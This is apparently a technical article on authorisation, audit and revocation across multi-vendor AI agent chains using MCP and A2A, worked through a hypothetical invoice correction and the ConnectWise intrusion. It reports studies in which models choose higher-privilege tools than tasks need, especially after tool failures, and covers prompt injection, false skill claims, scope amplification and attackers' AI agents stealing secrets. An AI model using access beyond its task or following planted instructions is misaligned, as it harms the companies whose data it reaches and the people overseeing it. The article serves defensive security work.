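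Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party sign a statement that the agent has the skill. The statement would identify the agent, its signing key and the period for which the statement is valid. Before delegating a sensitive task, the caller would verify the statement with the key of a third party it already trusts. The caller must not use a key that the card points to, because the operator could then supply both the false claim and the key that seems to confirm it.

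The researchers tested the idea in a mathematical model. False skill claims succeeded against A2A's existing protections but failed once the model included the third party's statement. In practice, somebody would have to test agents and take responsibility for the results. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the statement also doesn't cover what the agent does once it is running. A vendor could change the agent's model or instructions after the agent passes the test.

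### When authority grows along the chain

Attenuation, which Prakash's signed tokens enforce, means that authority can only narrow along a chain. If P₀ is the set of actions the employee may take, and P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the actions that A, B and C may take on the employee's behalf, the rule can be written as:

P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ P₃

Each set must fit inside the one before it, so that no company in the chain can do anything for the employee that the employee couldn't do directly.

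If the protocol doesn't require attenuation, authority can grow even when every credential is legitimate. Suppose A asks B only for a report on mismatched invoices, which requires read access. B's token for C also allows corrections, because B uses the same token for every customer. C's token for D also allows changes to bank details, because an administrator approved all the permissions at once.

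The instruction to write only a report is just text in A's message to B. B's agent will probably follow it, but if the agent makes a mistake or obeys a planted instruction, neither C nor D will block the change.

MCP's ban on passing tokens along doesn't prevent agents from reaching more tools than a task needs, because the protocol doesn't require the new credential at each hop to be narrower than the last.

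Authority can also grow in the middle of an A2A task, when an agent pauses the task to obtain another credential. Lotfi and colleagues call this authorisation scope amplification, another of the 11 flaws they confirmed. They classify it as an elevation of privilege, meaning a party gains more authority than it should have. Zheng and colleagues include the same narrowing rule among the checks in AgentThread, their tool for analysing agent protocols.

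Attenuation limits excess authority but doesn't remove it. A company may pass on everything it has received, so a chain that starts with broad permissions can keep them to the end. The rule also allows legitimate requests for more authority. B's agent may ask the employee for permission to correct an invoice, and the employee may grant it if their own role allows it. But the agent may not use permission from another source that the employee never gave.

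### How common excess permissions are

Excess permissions were common long before agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which the accounts of people and software across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs for tasks such as testing software), 99.8% of which had more privileges than they needed. Agents often work through the same access controls and can inherit the same excess.

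Permissions also tend to build up. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, servers request more scopes as they add features but keep those scopes after dropping the features. Its example is a Salesforce tool that needs one type of record but can retrieve every type.

Studies of MCP servers mostly measure what the servers can do. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) automatically analyzed the code of 2,562 MCP applications in 23 categories. Of these, 1,438 (56%) had functions for network access and 1,237 (48%) had functions for system resources. Less popular plugins often had a disproportionate number of high-risk operations. Some applications, such as web search tools, need network access, so 56% is not the share with excess permissions.

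*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers from public MCP platforms. It found 1,062 tools (8.7%), spread across 370 servers (27.2%), that an attacker could use in a sequence like the Snyk Labs case to bring in outside text, read private data or send data out.

The share of servers matters more to a deployer that connects several of them, because each added server raises the chance of including such a tool. If a deployer chose five at random from this sample, the chance that at least one would have such a tool would be about 80% (1 − 0.728⁵). Deployers don't choose servers at random, though, and one such tool might not be enough for an attack.

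According to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, Golan Yosef of Pynt, a company that sells API security, checked whether more than 280 popular servers processed input from unsafe sources and whether they allowed powerful actions. Yosef found that vulnerabilities rose rapidly when systems used several servers together.

Some high percentages in this field are detection rates and don't show how many servers are over-privileged. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports that its tool detected 100% of 491 samples from a benchmark of malicious tools, which covers 45 real servers. In another test, with nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the tool's code analysis caught both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers. Its analysis of the running servers caught all nine.

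#### Whether agents use their excess permissions

Permissions that a task doesn't need matter even without an attack, because many agents use them anyway. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested 11 models on tasks where they could choose between tools and one with lower privileges was enough. Some models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, broke least privilege in fewer than 10% of cases. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, which appears to summarise the same test, reports that six of the 11 did so in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios.

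Tool failures made this worse, because many agents quickly switched to a more powerful tool instead of trying another with low privileges. This is a particular concern in a multi-vendor system, where an agent depends on services it can't repair. A short outage at one vendor could lead an agent to use broader access elsewhere, even with no attacker involved.

The differences between models suggest that training could reduce the problem, and newer models may do better. Clearer information about tools might also help. MCP servers can attach hints about a tool's effects, but *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found no earlier evaluation of whether agents use these hints. Under the MCP specification, clients are not to trust the hints unless they trust the server.

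None of these studies compares the permissions companies have granted to working agents with the permissions their tasks required. The evidence suggests that excess access is widespread, but doesn't give a reliable rate for agents in everyday use.

### What narrower access costs

Developers have a good reason to give agents broad access. An agent is useful because it can choose its own steps, so nobody knows in advance which tools it will need. An invoice that doesn't match could be a duplicate, a currency error or fraud, and each possibility calls for different tools. An agent without the right tools has to leave the job to a person.

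An agent's needs vary, but that does not explain why it should have all of its access all of the time. One alternative is to issue a token scoped to a single task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes two such systems. AgenTRIM filters the available tools at each step, and PAuth infers the necessary permissions from a natural-language request.

Requests in ordinary language are often ambiguous. "Sort out last month's invoices" may or may not include permission to change them. A system that interprets the request too narrowly blocks legitimate work, while one that interprets it too broadly gives the agent more access than the task needs. An attacker who can influence the request may also be able to obtain broader permissions.

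Another option is step-up approval, in which the agent starts with a few low-risk permissions, such as reading, and requests more when an operation needs them. MCP's guidance lets a server ask for only the scopes the current operation needs, add related scopes that agents often use together, or add any that the agent may need soon. Asking for more scopes at once reduces interruptions but gives the agent more authority that it isn't using.

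*MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, from the software company WunderGraph, describes a different problem that the company's developers ran into. Their server asked for exactly the scopes each operation needed, but a client dropped its earlier scopes when it requested new ones. Each approval therefore removed a permission the agent needed for another operation, and the approval requests repeated endlessly.

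The current Model Context Protocol specification prevents this by telling clients to combine old and new scopes, but the token then gets broader with every approval. By the end of a long session, an agent that started with one scope may have every scope it has needed along the way. Starting each task with a new, narrow token would limit this build-up but require repeating some approvals.

People also get tired of approving agents' actions. The software developer Simon Willison argues that asking someone to click "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe. He prefers an automatic approval mode, but notes that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of the cases he discusses. He is more worried about planted instructions than about accidental damage.

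A deployer can require fewer approvals by reserving them for the actions that matter most. B's agent could read invoices freely and correct small errors within the limits of its task token, but would need a person's approval to change bank details or send data outside the company. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as the number of attacks stopped. It also notes that researchers have no agreed criteria for comparing such controls.

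Approval is harder to get when the request crosses company boundaries. If C's server requires another scope, the request goes to B's client, but the employee who knows what the task needs is dealing with A. B could decide without knowing what the employee wanted, or it could send the request back through A2A, but then the employee couldn't verify who had made it.

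## Why separate vendors' logs do not add up to one audit trail

Suppose that B's agent may correct invoices, and that it raises the total on invoice 8841 from €1,200 to €2,100. The company pays the higher amount and finds the error weeks later. It wants to know what led to the change and on whose authority the agent made it. In this hypothetical case, the four suppliers' logs contain these entries:

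| Supplier | Time on its own clock | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 10:14:02 | Employee 417 asked for an invoice check; opened task T-77 with vendor B |
| Vendor B | 10:14:09 | Task T-77 from vendor A; called C's correction tool as request 12 |
| Vendor C | 10:14:07 | Request 12 from vendor B; sent a change to D for the company's ledger |
| Service D | 10:14:08 | Vendor C changed invoice 8841 from €1,200 to €2,100 |

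Each supplier logged its own part correctly, although C appears to have received the request two seconds before B sent it. The company still can't reliably connect the employee in the first row to the change in the last row.

A log is software's time-stamped record of events. Telemetry is the data engineers collect to monitor a running system, including logs, measurements such as response times, and traces, which follow one request through several programs. Engineers mostly use telemetry to find faults, so they often keep only a sample and delete it soon after.

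The records in an audit trail, unlike those in an ordinary log, must be sufficient to reconstruct who did what, on whose authority and with what result. Attribution is the conclusion someone draws from those records about who was responsible.

Agents need fuller records than conventional programs do. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so an investigator can't rerun the invoice task and expect the same decision. Reid and colleagues recommend logging each agent's actions, handoffs, state changes and intermediate outputs, along with the relevant context.

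An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine adds the permissions in force when the agent acted, the reason the system allowed the action, and the origin of whatever the agent had read. That origin would matter if invoice 8841 contained a planted instruction, because B's record of the tool call would look the same with or without one. Recording the model's stated reasoning would help, but Reid and colleagues caution that such reasoning doesn't always match the strategy the model acts on.

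### What caused the change, and who authorised it

Reid and colleagues divide attribution into causal attribution, which establishes what led to an outcome, and principal attribution, which establishes whose authority was behind it. The company needs to know the cause to prevent a repeat and the principal to determine whether the change was allowed.

Causal attribution can fail in three ways:

- **Traceability:** the record is incomplete or scattered.
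- **Classification:** the record is complete, but investigators can't tell which step was decisive.
- **Diffuse causation:** no single step was decisive. A's agent might have shortened the employee's request, B's agent might have read the shorter version reasonably, and C's tool might have applied its usual currency.

Reid and colleagues treat the first two as problems that better record-keeping can solve. That seems optimistic for classification, since by their own definition the record is already complete. For diffuse causation, they conclude that investigators can attribute the outcome only to the participating agents as a group.

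Principal attribution fails when investigators have found the agent but can't connect it to an accountable person or organisation. The agent may use a credential that several principals share, serve many users without recording which one each task was for, or have no link to an owner in the identity system. D's entry has the first problem, because C uses one long-standing token for everything it does in the company's ledger.

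According to Reid and colleagues, mature standards can already close these gaps within one organisation. A company that runs every agent can impose one identity system and one log format, but the company in the invoice example can't.

### Where the invoice records fail to join

Reid and colleagues use the term "broken attribution chain" for cases where agents from different organisations interact and nobody can join their records. Each organisation sees only its own side, and information about the task is spread across several agents.

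The records can be joined only if six conditions are met. The table shows whether the invoice chain meets them, assuming that D keeps records for seven years and B for 30 days.

| What joining requires | What the invoice chain has | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|
| A shared correlation identifier, which marks all records of one job | T-77 links A to B, request 12 links B to C, nothing links C to D | Not after C, and not reliably between B and C |
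| Consistent identities | Each log after A's names only the previous supplier | No |
| Aligned clocks | Clocks that may differ by three seconds | Not for busy logs |
| Overlapping retention | 30 days at B, seven years at D | Only for 30 days |
| A right to see the other firms' records | The company has contracts with A and D | Not at B, and perhaps not at C |
| Protection against alteration | Each supplier controls its own log | Nobody outside can check |

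The request number 12 does not reliably link B's log to C's, because MCP allows request numbers to be reused. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires every request to have an identifier, but it only has to differ from those of the sender's other unanswered requests. Once C has replied, B can use 12 again, and C's other clients can use it too. C's log for the day may therefore contain many entries for request 12.

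Investigators can't group B's calls by session number either, because the July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions. They could instead use an identifier that C issues for work spanning several calls, but a single correction doesn't need one.

The identities are also hard to match because "B's agent" can mean several things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority someone has delegated to it. A might record the name on B's Agent Card, while B records the process that handled the task and C records the account its token belongs to. One configured agent can run as thousands of processes at once, so even a correct name may not identify the copy that made the mistake.

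MCP's ban on passing tokens along does keep each log entry accurate about the immediate caller. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) warns that without the ban, a server couldn't tell its clients apart when they used tokens issued elsewhere.

#### Matching records by time

Without a shared identifier, an investigator might try to match B's call to C's log by time. Suppose C handles 200 calls a minute, and the two clocks may differ by three seconds either way. B recorded its call at 10:14:09, so the matching entry could be anywhere between 10:14:06 and 10:14:12 in C's log. That six-second window contains about 20 calls:

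200 calls per minute × 6 seconds ÷ 60 seconds per minute = 20 calls

If the link from C to D is equally uncertain, each of those 20 calls has about 20 possible matches in D's log, making about 400 possible pairs. If the clocks agreed to within 0.05 seconds, the window would shrink to 0.1 seconds and contain, on average, only about 0.3 unrelated calls, though network delays would widen it again.

An investigator could also match records by their contents. The invoice number might identify the right entry at once, but a call that lists all of last month's payments has no invoice number, and B may have sent the same correction twice after a timeout, so two entries could match. Someone would also have to search C's records, which include other customers' data.

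#### How long the records survive

Investigators can reconstruct the chain only until the supplier with the shortest retention period deletes its records. In one case described by Infosecurity Magazine, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, but nobody notified the agency concerned, Services Australia, until 10 September, 84 days later. By then, B in the invoice example would have deleted its records. The delay can be much shorter when both companies are already investigating. Hugging Face disclosed its July 2026 intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected its own agents to it four days later.

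### Linking records with a trace identifier

W3C Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, provides the missing correlation identifier. Each program passes a short value called "traceparent" to the next. The example in the Model Context Protocol overview is:

```text
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The first two characters give the format's version. The next 32 are the trace identifier, which stays the same for the whole job. The next 16 identify the caller's current step and change at every hop. The last two hold settings, and 01 here means the caller may have recorded this trace.

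In the invoice chain, A would create the trace identifier, and B, C and D would each record it and pass it on. An investigator could then search all four logs for that identifier. The step identifiers would also show which call led to which, even though C's clock is behind B's.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source telemetry project, adds shared names for what the records describe, such as an agent starting a task or running a tool. Its conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) put the trace values in each request's metadata. MCP's C# development kit and other software already did this before MCP officially adopted the practice. According to the official record of that decision, the exact names matter because traces would break and logs would no longer match if one developer wrote "traceparent" and another put a prefix before it.

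The current rules on tracing and logging vary in strength:

| Provision | Strength | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier in MCP | Must | Matches a reply to its request |
| Trace values in MCP | Optional, but must follow the W3C formats if present | Can link records from several suppliers |
| Client and server names in MCP | Should, unless someone has configured the software to omit them | Shows what each program calls itself |
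| Log messages from an MCP server to its client | May, and only if the client asks | Helps with debugging |
| Tracing and logging in A2A | Recommended in the project's guidance for enterprise use | Can link and explain tasks |

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server must reject a request that omits the protocol version, but it doesn't have to reject one that lacks a trace identifier. The protocol also doesn't verify client and server names, which are meant for display, logging and debugging and should not be used for security decisions. A log entry that identifies its source only as "vendor-b-agent" could therefore have come from any program using that name.

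MCP's tools specification also recommends that clients log tool use for audit purposes. Such logs would cover B's calls to C, but the recommendation wouldn't make C keep a matching record or give the company access to either record.

A2A's enterprise guidance recommends that clients and servers pass trace values in ordinary web headers and include task identifiers in their logs. Every supplier therefore has to do some work to pass the trace from A to D. B's software has to copy the identifier from a web header into MCP metadata, and C's has to copy it back into a header for D. A related MCP proposal covers the conversion from MCP metadata to a web header.

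#### MCP's logging feature

MCP's logging feature lets a server send messages about a request to the client that made it, but it isn't an audit trail. Under Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), these messages must not contain credentials, personal identifying information or internal details that could help an attacker, so C couldn't use them to tell B which employee a change was for. The rule applies only to messages sent to clients, so it doesn't prevent C from keeping fuller records.

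The July 2026 version deprecated this feature, so new software should not adopt it, and the project could remove it on or after 28 July 2027. The project directs developers to OpenTelemetry or, for servers running on the user's own machine, to the standard error stream, where programs usually write diagnostic messages. Companies lose little that they could have used in an audit, but they can't expect MCP itself to collect audit records.

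Another change in the same version of Model Context Protocol may be more useful. Requests sent over the web must now give the operation and the tool's name in separate headers, and servers reject requests whose headers and contents don't match. The change was meant to let gateways direct traffic between clients and servers without reading the contents. A company that runs its own gateway could use the headers to record which tools its agents call without storing the invoices. In the invoice example, though, the calls go from B to C without passing through the company's gateway.

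#### What a trace identifier can't establish

A trace identifier links records, but it is unsigned and doesn't prove that they are true. If a fault in B's software attached the identifier from another customer's task to the invoice correction, C and D would record that identifier as received, and an investigator would connect the change to the wrong employee. A token with signed, nested actor claims would be better evidence of who delegated the work, though it wouldn't record what happened afterwards.

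Sampling can also leave gaps. If each of the four suppliers independently kept one trace in ten, all four would have records of only one job in 10,000. The setting at the end of the traceparent value lets them keep the same tenth, but records of nine jobs in ten would still be missing. Sampling is reasonable for finding faults, which tend to recur, but unsuitable for reconstructing one disputed payment.

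The W3C standard also lets a company replace an incoming trace identifier with a new one at the edge of its network, partly for security. If B does this, it has to record which new identifier replaced each old one. Otherwise the trace identifiers no longer connect the logs before B to those from B onward, even though every supplier uses the standard.

### Signed records held by each company

Reid and colleagues propose what they call a federated audit infrastructure. Each company keeps its own part of the record and signs it, and a shared identity system lets investigators join the parts. The companies also need a shared log that reveals tampering. For the invoice chain, it could work like this:

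1. Each supplier records the trace identifier, the verified identity of its caller, the action, the permission it relied on and the result.
2. With each new entry, the supplier stores a hash of the previous one. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, so changing an old entry would change every fingerprint after it.
3. At regular intervals, the supplier signs its latest fingerprint and deposits it in the shared log.
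4. After an incident, the suppliers hand over the relevant entries. Investigators check them against the deposited fingerprints, then join them using the trace identifier and the callers' identities.

The deposit is essential. A supplier that kept all the fingerprints to itself could rewrite its log and compute new ones.

According to Reid and colleagues, a signature shows that the participant committed to the record's accuracy. It doesn't prove that the recorded action took place, and a supplier could sign a false entry or leave one out. The signed records are more useful when compared. If C has signed an entry for a request from B and B has no matching entry, investigators know that one of the two records is wrong. They have no such check on what happened inside B, including what its agent read before deciding to change the total.

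The shared identity system is harder to arrange than the signatures. Reid and colleagues argue that companies can repair the broken chain through a shared governance framework, but the companies in the invoice chain have none. Even companies that want to cooperate may have bought incompatible identity products, and Reid and colleagues find that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting those products. Where agents interact without common rules, there may be nobody with the authority to issue identities.

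There is also little evidence that the whole arrangement works. Reid and colleagues take the idea of a shared log from AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that discusses such a log for several principals within one organisation. They argue that the idea would extend to separate organisations, but they don't describe a case where it has.

A company can find many of the gaps before an incident. Infosecurity Magazine suggests choosing one agent and one consequential action from the previous week, then trying to explain the action using only existing records. Reid and colleagues describe a similar exercise for finished workflows and recommend measuring how accurately and quickly reviewers reconstruct them and which handoffs they miss. A company that tried this with one ledger change would soon learn whether B would answer its questions.

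### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Three articles divide the work:

- **Article 12** requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, has to build this in.
- **Article 19** requires the provider to keep those logs, to the extent that they are under its control, for at least six months unless other law says otherwise.
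- **Article 26** requires the same of the deployer for the logs under its control.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

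Matching invoices is not on the list, so the Act probably wouldn't require any of the logs in the example. If a similar chain screened job applicants, the provider and the employer would each have to keep the logs under their control, but neither would have to obtain B's or C's logs. A vendor that only runs a tool server may not be the provider of a high-risk AI system. The articles also don't require companies to use a common identifier.

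The Act's six-month minimum retention period would still make it more likely that some of the records exist when investigators ask for them. The 84-day delay in the Australian case falls within six months but exceeds B's 30-day retention period. The companies would have to agree separately on how to join and share the records.

### Why companies withhold records

Suppliers that don't want to reveal a delegation chain have even more reason to withhold a full audit trail, which also records the content of the work. To explain the change to invoice 8841, B might have to disclose the invoice, the employee's request and the instructions given to B's own agent. B's customers may have forbidden it to share the invoice or the request, and the instructions would be useful to its competitors. Data protection law also allows a company to share only the personal data that the purpose requires.

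Trace data can leak information too. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) reserves a field called "baggage", where programs can pass on details of their choice. If A put the employee's email address there, every later supplier could receive it. MCP leaves this to developers, who should follow the data-handling guidance for their own setting. A random trace identifier reveals much less, but two suppliers can still compare logs and find that they worked on the same job.

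Companies also keep records private to protect their reputations, and Reid and colleagues expect this to continue to limit public reporting of agent failures. The vendor whose agent made the mistake has the most useful records, but also the strongest reason to withhold them.

#### Disclosing only the relevant entries

Selective disclosure lets a company reveal only one record and prove that it belongs to a log the company committed to earlier. At 200 calls a minute, C makes 288,000 log entries a day. It could compute a fingerprint of each entry, combine the fingerprints in pairs, and repeat until one is left, which it would sign and deposit with the other companies.

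To prove later that the entry for invoice 8841 was in the log, C would reveal the entry and the fingerprints needed to recompute the last one. The number of combining steps grows with the logarithm of the number of entries:

log₂(288,000) ≈ 18.1, so at most 19 fingerprints

They take up 608 bytes, at 32 bytes each. The other 287,999 entries stay hidden as long as C adds a random value to each entry before computing its fingerprint. Otherwise, someone could guess the contents of a short entry and check the guess against the fingerprint.

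The proof covers the entry C reveals, but it doesn't show that C has revealed every relevant entry. If C's software sent the correction to D twice, C could disclose only one call. D's log would show both, so companies should compare the number of calls recorded on each side of a link. C can also omit an entry before it computes the day's fingerprints, and then only B's or D's records can reveal the omission.

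An independent auditor could search the complete logs in confidence and report only what concerns invoice 8841. This would catch omissions that any party makes when it chooses what to disclose, and B wouldn't have to show its agent's instructions to A or the company. But the suppliers would have to agree on an auditor before an incident, pay for the work and trust the auditor with their secrets.

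Placeholders can protect personal data in the meantime. Reid and colleagues describe software that gives agents a label in place of a customer's name and stores the real name separately. Suppliers could keep their logs the same way and reveal the name behind a label only during an investigation. But the employee's entries would match only if all four logs used the same label, which would let the suppliers link everything the employee does. Using a new label for each task would prevent this and still let investigators follow a single job.

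Competing companies sometimes cooperate without pooling their records. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which the payments network Swift and 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns while keeping customer data private. Shared patterns can show that many invoices are changing in the same suspicious way, but an investigator who wants to know who authorised the change to invoice 8841 needs the individual entries.

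## Why withdrawing an agent's access often leaves access behind

After finding the error on invoice 8841, the company may decide that vendor B's agent should no longer change its ledger. It asks vendor A to stop sending work to B, and A does so the same day. But B still has a token for vendor C's server, C still has a token for the ledger at service D, and nobody has told either of them. B's agent could be halfway through a task and still correcting invoices.

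Residual access is access that still works after someone has revoked the authority behind it. It is easy to miss because people use "withdrawing access" for several different events:

| Event | What happens | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A credential reaches the end date its issuer gave it | A refresh token that can obtain a new one |
| Revocation | Someone withdraws a credential or permission early | Tokens that services accept without asking the issuer, and tokens that other parties obtained from the first one |
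| Ending a session | A user signs out, or software closes a connection | Tokens the agent obtained during the session |
| Deleting an agent | Someone removes its program or settings | Its keys and permissions at other companies |
| Removing residual access | Someone finds and closes every remaining route | Nothing, if the search was complete |

Revoking a token can take a single request, but removing the access that remains takes longer because someone has to look for everything the token's holder obtained or changed while the token was valid. Closing a session does even less, since it can leave the credential live, as happened in an MCP session that Zheng and colleagues traced with their AgentThread tool.

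### Why a revoked token can keep working

Many access tokens are self-contained, meaning they hold all the information a service needs to check them. D checks the issuer's signature, the expiry time, the intended recipient and the scopes, then accepts or refuses the request without contacting anyone. Revoking the token doesn't change its contents, so D keeps accepting it until it expires.

Some hotel locks work this way. The lock reads the checkout date from the key card and has no connection to reception, so cancelling the card in the receptionist's computer doesn't stop it from opening the door.

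Developers choose self-contained tokens because D can answer faster and keep working while the authorisation server is down. The alternative is a reference token, a random string that D has to check with the authorisation server. The server can reject the token as soon as someone revokes it, but D then depends on the server for every request it answers.

### Three ways to spread the news

**Token revocation.** RFC 7009, an OAuth standard from 2013, lets a client tell an authorisation server to revoke a token. The server must be able to revoke refresh tokens and should be able to revoke access tokens. If it can do both, revoking a refresh token should also revoke the access tokens from the same grant.

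The request reaches only the authorisation server. If D accepts self-contained tokens, the server needs some other way to tell D that a token has been cancelled, and RFC 7009 doesn't define one. The server must also refuse to cancel a token that belongs to a client other than the one making the request. B can therefore give up its own token for C, but it can't cancel C's token for D. The company can't cancel C's token through RFC 7009 either, although D will probably let the company's administrator disconnect C from a settings page.

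**Status checks.** Under RFC 7662 (2015), D sends a token to the authorisation server and asks whether the token is still active. The reply for a revoked token can be as short as `{"active": false}`.

If D checked a token on every call, and the token was used 200 times a minute, D would send the authorisation server 288,000 queries a day. Reusing each answer for a minute would reduce that to 1,440, but a revoked token could then work for up to another minute. D also has to decide what to do when the server doesn't reply. Refusing every request stops legitimate work, and accepting every request lets revoked tokens through. One compromise is to check every change to bank details and reuse recent answers for less risky requests.

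**Shared security signals.** The OpenID Shared Signals Framework lets one company send signed security events to another as they happen. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines some of those events, such as the end of a session or a change to a credential. With such a connection to D, the company's identity provider could report that employee 417's session had ended, so D wouldn't have to check repeatedly.

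D still decides how to respond, and it has to identify whom the event is about. In the invoice chain, D has only C's token, so it couldn't match the event to any access. Identity dilution therefore makes both attribution and revocation harder.

| Method | When access stops | Main cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation (RFC 7009) | At once at the authorisation server, but perhaps only at expiry elsewhere | One request for each grant or token | The requesting client's own tokens at that server |
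| Status check (RFC 7662) | At the next call, or when a remembered answer runs out | Regular queries and dependence on the issuer | Services that ask, about tokens whose issuer answers |
| Shared Signals and CAEP | Soon after the event, if the recipient acts on it | Building and running a link between each pair of companies | Linked companies, for users and sessions they can recognise |

A large company might use all three with its main suppliers. None of them reaches B or C unless those vendors take part.

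### How three one-hour tokens can last 178 minutes

Token exchange can extend access well beyond the life of any single token. The standard treats an exchange as a one-time event and leaves it up to each deployment whether revoking the original token also revokes the new one.

Suppose three successive tokens each last 60 minutes, and software exchanges each one a minute before it expires. Someone revokes the first grant just after the authorisation server issues it, but nobody further along the chain finds out.

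| Token | Issued (minute) | Exchanged (minute) | Expires (minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 59 | 60 |
| Second | 59 | 118 | 119 |
| Third | 118 | Not exchanged | 178 |

For *n* tokens that last *L* minutes each, with every exchange *d* minutes before expiry, the longest access is:

*nL* − (*n* − 1)*d* = 3 × 60 − 2 × 1 = 178 minutes

Each further exchange would add 59 minutes, so 25 tokens would cover more than a day. Unless the number of exchanges is limited, access has no fixed end, even though no token lasts longer than an hour.

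If derived tokens cannot expire later than the first, the second and third must also expire at minute 60, which ends access. Checking the first grant at each exchange has the same effect here, because the exchange at minute 59 would fail. If only the second exchange included the check, access would end at minute 119.

The 178 minutes is a worst case. If B and C exchanged their tokens within seconds of receiving them, all three tokens would expire at about minute 60. Access lasts the full 178 minutes only if a job keeps renewing it, as an agent working overnight might. A strict limit would interrupt those same jobs, because after an hour the agent would need a new grant from someone who may be asleep.

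Shorter-lived tokens reduce the problem without any messages between companies. A chain of three five-minute tokens, with each exchange made a minute before expiry, would last 13 minutes in total. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) recommends that tokens for most agent operations expire within minutes. But the foundation's members have seen working systems in which companies kept tokens with four-month lifetimes in vaults for agents to use.

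Short-lived tokens limit how long stolen access lasts, but an attacker can still do damage before they expire. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes a case from Microsoft in which an AI agent searched GitHub for application secrets and took data from Azure Key Vault, a store for passwords and keys, within five minutes.

### Update streams that continue after permission ends

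The token calculation assumes that a service checks a token on every request. In A2A, a client can instead open a stream and receive updates while a task runs. A2ABreak found that an open stream can continue after the client's authorisation has been withdrawn.

Access can outlast a revocation because of when agents check credentials. Lotfi and colleagues explain that A2A carries all credentials at the transport layer, alongside a request and outside the message. If agent A asks agent B for updates every minute, it presents a credential each time, and B can refuse the next request after a revocation. If A opens a stream instead, it presents a credential once, and B sends all later updates over the same connection. B may have no reason to check the credential again.

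Suppose the company withdraws A's permission while B's agent is halfway through last month's invoices. A can't open a new stream, but the existing one may keep delivering supplier names and payment details until the task ends or the connection breaks. A short-lived token doesn't help unless B closes the stream when the token expires.

B could link each stream to the permission that opened it, close the stream when that permission ends, and recheck the permission at regular intervals in case it missed a revocation message. A company that runs an A2A agent can build this itself, but its customers can't easily tell whether it has, so they would need to test for it.

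Stopping the stream and stopping the task are also separate actions. If B only closes the connection, A stops seeing updates, but B's agent may keep changing records.

### Retired agents whose credentials survive

An owner may also leave an agent's access in place because they think the agent is gone. A developer might build an invoice agent with an API key for D, use the agent for one audit and then delete it. D checks only the key, so it cannot detect that the agent is gone. Anyone who finds a copy of the key, perhaps in an old settings file, can still read the ledger.

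The risk depends on the type of credential. A token that expires in minutes will probably stop working before the developer finishes deleting the agent, but an API key may never expire. If the agent used an employee's password, the company can't cancel the agent's access without also interrupting the employee's. According to the OpenID Foundation, persistent keys and long-lived tokens make revocation "slow and unreliable".

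Access can also remain if the developer deletes the agent before cancelling its keys and permissions, because the agent's settings may contain the only list of services it used. It is safer to cancel the keys and permissions first, confirm that they no longer work, and then delete the agent.

Access can also remain after a company stops using a supplier. During a 2026 intrusion, the software company ConnectWise told its partners to check customer accounts with dormant connections to SkyKick, a backup product it had bought in 2024 and renamed. Customers that no longer used the product could still have its application in their systems, with the permissions an administrator had approved.

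### The ConnectWise Cloud Backup case

The ConnectWise intrusion closely resembles the invoice chain because customers had given a supplier's software lasting access that worked without anyone signing in, much like C's access to the ledger at D. It differs in that the AI agents belonged to the attackers, and the intrusion involved application identities in Microsoft 365, not MCP or A2A.

ConnectWise sells mainly to IT firms that run technology for smaller companies. Its Cloud Backup service copied those companies' emails, files and chats. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) reports that an administrator at each company gave the application broad permissions in the company's tenant, which is its own separate Microsoft 365 environment. According to the security company Huntress, one ConnectWise credential worked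 in every tenant that had approved the application.

Attackers obtained that credential, though it isn't clear how. Microsoft attributed the campaign to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group used ARTEX, a penetration-testing framework whose AI agents plan and carry out an attack after a person sets the goal.

#### How many customers the attackers reached

According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, Microsoft counted attempts to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants. Huntress confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants by 16 October 2026. A day later, Huntress had found activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 tenants, with more than 300 successful sign-ins.

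These figures measure different things, and none is a count of stolen data. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* quotes Microsoft's caution that a successful sign-in "does not necessarily indicate that customer data was accessed or exfiltrated".

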